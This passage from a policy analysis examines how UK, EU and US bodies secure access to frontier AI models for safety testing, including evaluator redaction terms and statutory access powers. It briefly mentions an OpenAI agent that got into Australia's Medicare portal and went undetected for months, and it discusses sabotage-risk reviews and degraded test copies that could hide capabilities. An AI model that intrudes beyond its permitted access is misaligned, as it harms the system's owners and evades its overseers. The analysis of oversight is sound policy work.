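Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026, when it began giving six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. METR publishes the results of its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto but can still require certain narrow redactions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also stressed. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out terms for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.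 These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | What can it redact? | Do readers learn of redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes | Anything, in effect | Yes, METR described them |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026, on Anthropic's older terms | Yes | Any part | Yes, METR reported none |
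| METR's review of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | No | Non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information | Unclear |
| AISI and CAISI | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

A developer's right to redact can matter a lot even without a veto. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", and nearly everything METR learns inside the company is non-public. Brinsa complained that the public got METR's verdict on Anthropic's speed without the evidence. But METR could tell readers when important evidence was missing, and it still publicly disagreed with the company. It thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed one of the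 company's early-warning thresholds.

METR has sometimes gone further and judged the redactions themselves. When it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed how much Anthropic had cut and whether its stated reasons were good. This meant that a reviewer without Anthropic's interest in hiding the missing passages had seen them, although readers could not.

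Anthropic also published standards for its evaluators, including a rule against holding shares in the company they evaluate. AISI has published no such rule for its testers.

AISI may have more freedom in practice than METR had under its older terms. It is part of a government, its budget does not depend on developers, and in August and September 2026 it published criticism that no company would have chosen to release. But METR can point to written terms when somebody questions its independence, while AISI has to ask people to trust it. AISI could fix much of this, without revealing secrets about a model, by adding a few sentences to each report stating whether the developer saw a draft, what changes it requested, and whether any cut affected a conclusion.

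Disclosing the terms would not satisfy everyone. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' opaque judgement, and that other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. This is a good argument for publishing results like those of the October investigation, which outsiders can dispute. It is much weaker for results that would help someone attack a hospital or make a pathogen, and much of AISI's work is of that kind.

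AISI is giving METR transcripts and access for an independent review of the July incident. It has not published the terms, including whether it can redact METR's findings about AISI's mistakes.

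## Whether legal powers could replace voluntary access

AISI and developers can keep their terms private because the terms are set by voluntary agreements, which either side can decline or let lapse. A statute would be public and would bind companies that preferred not to take part. Parliament could probably use one to require access to a model, a set of documents and a minimum testing period for products on sale in Britain. It could do much less to ensure that developers gave testers good help, and nothing about models they never sold in Britain.

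### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard AISI and senior officials last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November.

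In that report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The withholding of Mythos 5.1 in September is an example, since AISI could ask Anthropic for the model but could not require the company to provide it.

An access power would achieve little unless some of the other nine gaps were also closed. A regulator that found a model dangerous would also need a threshold for unacceptable risk (the first gap) and a power to restrict or halt the launch (the seventh). If either were missing, the developer could hand over the model, read the results and launch anyway. The committee also wants independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release, and mandatory reporting of incidents.

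The threshold may be the hardest part of the law to write. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Tony Blair Institute suggests a narrow bill that leaves thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to later technical decisions. Such a bill would go out of date less quickly, but Parliament would vote only on an outline, and officials would make most of the important choices.

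The MPs did not present access powers as a complete answer, acknowledging that firms based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. They therefore thought five approaches might be needed together: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

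### Who would hold the power

The committee wants to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with developers and its access to talent, which suggests giving any new powers to another body. The Tony Blair Institute argues explicitly that a regulatory role for AISI "would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It proposes making AISI an arm's-length body that improves testing methods, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments of developers.

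An unnamed research group called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. ControlAI wants AISI to become such a regulator. It argues that ministers had already promised to move AISI from an advisory to a statutory body, but, as SCL noted, that promise concerned only AISI's voluntary role.

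Separation would be expensive if the regulator had to hire its own testers, because it would compete with AISI for the same people under the same pay rules. The EU's AI Act offers an alternative by letting the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. A British regulator could similarly have the power to demand a model and then ask AISI to test it, though developers might then trust AISI less.

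### The clause in the cyber bill

The Labour government had promised to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In October 2026 it took the narrower step of amending a bill already before Parliament.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill builds on 2018 regulations that protect the networks of essential services. It would let existing regulators impose larger, turnover-based penalties for serious breaches by companies tied to critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that the government could not "rely solely" on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in a speech the same day the minister promised amendments on identifying and reporting serious AI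 incidents and near misses, and on making sure that somebody could review them properly.

The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented the change as a way to understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

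Smith (2026) read the clause much more broadly in a critical UnHerd article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On that reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and penalise those that did not comply. Smith also complained that the clause arrived so late that Parliament had perhaps one day, 26 October, to examine it.

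Both descriptions can be right, because ministers can draft a power broadly and intend to use it narrowly. The breadth still matters because a later government would have the same power and would not be bound by that intention.

Even the broad reading falls well short of what the committee asked for. Smith explains that the bill covers a developer as a critical supplier, for instance because an energy company or a data centre uses its model. The power therefore depends on British customers, and an unreleased model has none. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so no British energy company could have been using it. A regulator might argue that Anthropic was already a supplier because of its other models, and so had to answer questions about the new one too. Anthropic could contest that, and a court would have to decide.

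| | Under the October clause |
|---|---|
| Review of a serious AI incident affecting essential services | Yes, this is its stated purpose |
| Inspection and testing of a model that essential services already use | Yes, on Smith's reading |
| A standing right for AISI to test every frontier model before release | No sign of one in either description |
| Help from the developer's engineers | No sign of it in either description |

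The clause also does little to provide the power to stop a launch, the seventh gap the committee identified. Computer Weekly reported a separate proposal, supported by 11 MPs, for emergency powers to switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a significant risk. The government did not endorse it.

The clause could help most with incident reporting. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the result would depend on which organisations the rules covered, which models counted as "frontier" and what counted as an incident. Baker also pointed out that a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the intrusion took months to detect and disclose.

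None of this will happen quickly. Even before the amendment, Pinsent Masons said, the timetable for putting the bill into practice stretched into 2029.

### Burnham's principles and Reynolds's warning

On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He quoted a letter he had received from AISI the day before. It warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham then set out four principles, which Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published in a transcript:

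- people keep control of AI and can intervene when it goes wrong
- developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies
- AI serves good ends, and developers keep powerful models away from bad actors

The third principle is close to what the committee wanted. But Burnham offered it as the start of an international discussion, to continue through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and did not propose a law requiring it. Byrne asked whether the companies would go along, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed, but he did not say that any company had agreed to be bound.

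On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine, and to cover open models too. The next day Reynolds rejected mandatory testing on the BBC. According to Business Quarter, which reported both statements, the government wanted an international agreement first, including a proposed Manchester Compact on AI safety, but was keeping the option of acting sooner.

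Reynolds was right that losing access would hurt. The government uses frontier models for defence. Muncaster reported that officials had used them to find more than 400 flaws in public sector software, which they then fixed. If Britain got the best models later than attackers did, some flaws like these would stay open longer.

A testing law might not cause that loss. Part of Reynolds's argument, as Business Quarter reported it, concerned laws meant to restrict the pace of AI development. A law that requires a developer to lend testers a model for two weeks would impose much less on the developer, so the objection to pace restrictions does not necessarily apply to it.

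A hypothetical company that earns £500 million a year in Britain would lose about £19 million if a testing rule delayed its new model by two weeks and it made no British sales in that time. In practice it would lose less, because customers would keep using the previous model. If it left Britain, it would lose £500 million every year. On these figures, a company would delay its British launch rather than leave the market.

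A stronger version of Reynolds's argument is that a company accepting a British test has to consider what happens when thirty other governments ask for their own. It would have to trust each of them with an unreleased model. Nick Clegg made a similar complaint for Meta in 2024, and an international agreement would address it more fully than a British law could.

The best available figures suggest that a British access law would modestly increase the share of models delayed or withheld in the UK. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else must explain its 7%. If an access law raised the UK rate to the EU's, four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. That may overstate the effect,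 because other EU digital rules also put developers off. But the figures count every release equally, and one withheld flagship model could matter more to British cyber defence than dozens of minor ones.

### The EU's power to demand a model

The EU already has the kind of power that British ministers resist. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. For an evaluation, it can request source code and access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a period for access. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

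A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

The Act also requires developers to tell the Commission within two weeks when a model passes a set amount of training compute, or when they know that it will. AISI has no right to such notice, and British ministers will not list the models it has tested. In April 2026 they said only that it had tested more than 30, according to Parallel Parliament.

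The Act's evaluation power is less useful for testing before release, because most of the Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market. The two grounds for an evaluation also suit an investigation better than a routine check before every launch. A developer that launches in the US a month before Europe may have complied with the Act, yet people anywhere could already be using the model against European targets by the time it launches in Europe.

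The Commission could enforce these powers only from 2 August 2026. That gave the AI Office four months to make a demand by early December, and left developers hardly any time to contest one. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation rather than these powers.

The European example gives some support to the case for legal powers. A legislature wrote an access right and attached a serious penalty, and nearly nine in ten releases still arrived on time. The Act also binds companies that would not volunteer, such as Meta, which refused to sign the accompanying voluntary code. RUSI's observation that developers are wary of the AI Office because it is a regulator supports the partnership view. ENISA's experience fits the view that Washington decides, because an agency in a bloc of 450 million people had to wait just as AISI did.

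### Federal pressure and state audits in the US

Conner (2026) argued in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that President Trump's voluntary preview scheme was in practice a form of licensing, which the June order had ruled out. Outsiders did not know which models the unpublished framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

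If the framework does restrict sharing, a British access law could force a company to choose which government to obey, and an American company would almost certainly obey the US government.

Anthropic's two best models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days after the Commerce Department's June order. Rasser (2026) argued for intermediate options in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A legal power to require access is one such option, since officials who can demand a test have less reason to ban a model.

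The June dispute is also the best evidence against the idea that compulsion destroys cooperation. Afterwards, Anthropic offered the US government more early access, and OpenAI agreed to limit its next model when officials asked. Fear probably played a part, and neither case shows how candid the companies' engineers were. Britain could not expect the same response, because it cannot shut down an American company's worldwide business by letter. The federal scheme therefore supports the view that Washington holds the decisive power, but only partly supports the case for a British law.

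Some US states rely on disclosure and audits instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, called the Illinois law the first state law to require such audits.

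An audit gives an outsider a legal reason to check a developer's work, though it does not give a government agency the model. The developer cannot refuse the audit altogether because it disliked last year's findings, which answers part of Newton-Rex's complaint that voluntary testing cannot be enforced. But annual audits are infrequent. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's flagship for 69 days, and at that pace a company would go through about five flagships between audits. Audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company keeps its promises than to finding out what its newest model can do.

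The states can also regulate the use of models before release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. California already asks large developers for regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The Commons committee also wants controls on internal use, and AISI's letter to Burnham was largely about it. But most of the models these controls would cover run on the premises of companies that California can regulate and Britain cannot, and a condition on British sales does not apply to models that a company keeps for internal use.

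### What a statute could and could not secure

AISI learned from voluntary access that its testers need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the rules that monitors follow, protection from account bans, and enough time. Parliament could put much of this into law.

| What testers use | Could a British law require it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale in Britain | Yes | The developer can launch elsewhere first |
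| A reduced-safeguard version | Yes, if the rules define one | A poorly made copy could hide what the model can do |
| Documents and incident reports | Yes | Testers may not know which documents exist |
| A minimum testing period | Yes | The developer may delay the British launch |
| Engineers' help | Attendance at meetings | Effort and ideas |
| Candour | Only indirectly | Silence is harder to punish than a lie |
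| A model never offered in Britain | No | Parliament has nothing to make conditional |

Legal powers would probably work better than voluntary access for obtaining documents. When AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had reasoned badly, it could not confirm the cause without training information that Anthropic had. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded that information. Officials could also use those powers to obtain a developer's private risk assessments and compare them with the public ones, as METR did with Anthropic's estimate of its research speed.

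A demand for a reduced-safeguard version would be harder to enforce. A developer could comply by supplying a copy whose training had damaged its abilities as well as its refusals, and testers would then underestimate the danger. AISI could catch the worst cases by rerunning the developer's published tests and looking for lower scores. It would still need the developer's engineers to explain any gap, and engineers compelled to attend a meeting could answer each question correctly without volunteering anything. A statute probably could not compel the kind of back-and-forth through which AISI helped OpenAI strengthen its biological safeguards.

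Parliament could also encourage candour by making it an offence to mislead testers and by protecting employees who tell testers what their employer left out. The committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers as its tenth gap. These measures may be less of a burden than they seem, since developers that are already honest with AISI would not have to change anything.

Parliament's least damaging option might be to make compulsion a reserve power, which a regulator could use only after a developer had refused a reasonable request. Developers that already work well with AISI would notice little change, and one that refused would have to explain why to a regulator with authority over it. This arrangement is the most likely to satisfy both those who favour partnership and those who favour public powers. However, some companies might offer less than they do now, giving only enough to avoid triggering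 the power.

A reserve power still would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September if the White House had asked Anthropic to hold the model back and Anthropic was selling it only to American organisations. But a British law could require a developer doing business in Britain to tell the regulator, in confidence, when it has withheld a model from AISI and whether another government asked it to. Ministers would then at least have known whether to raise the matter with the company or with Washington.
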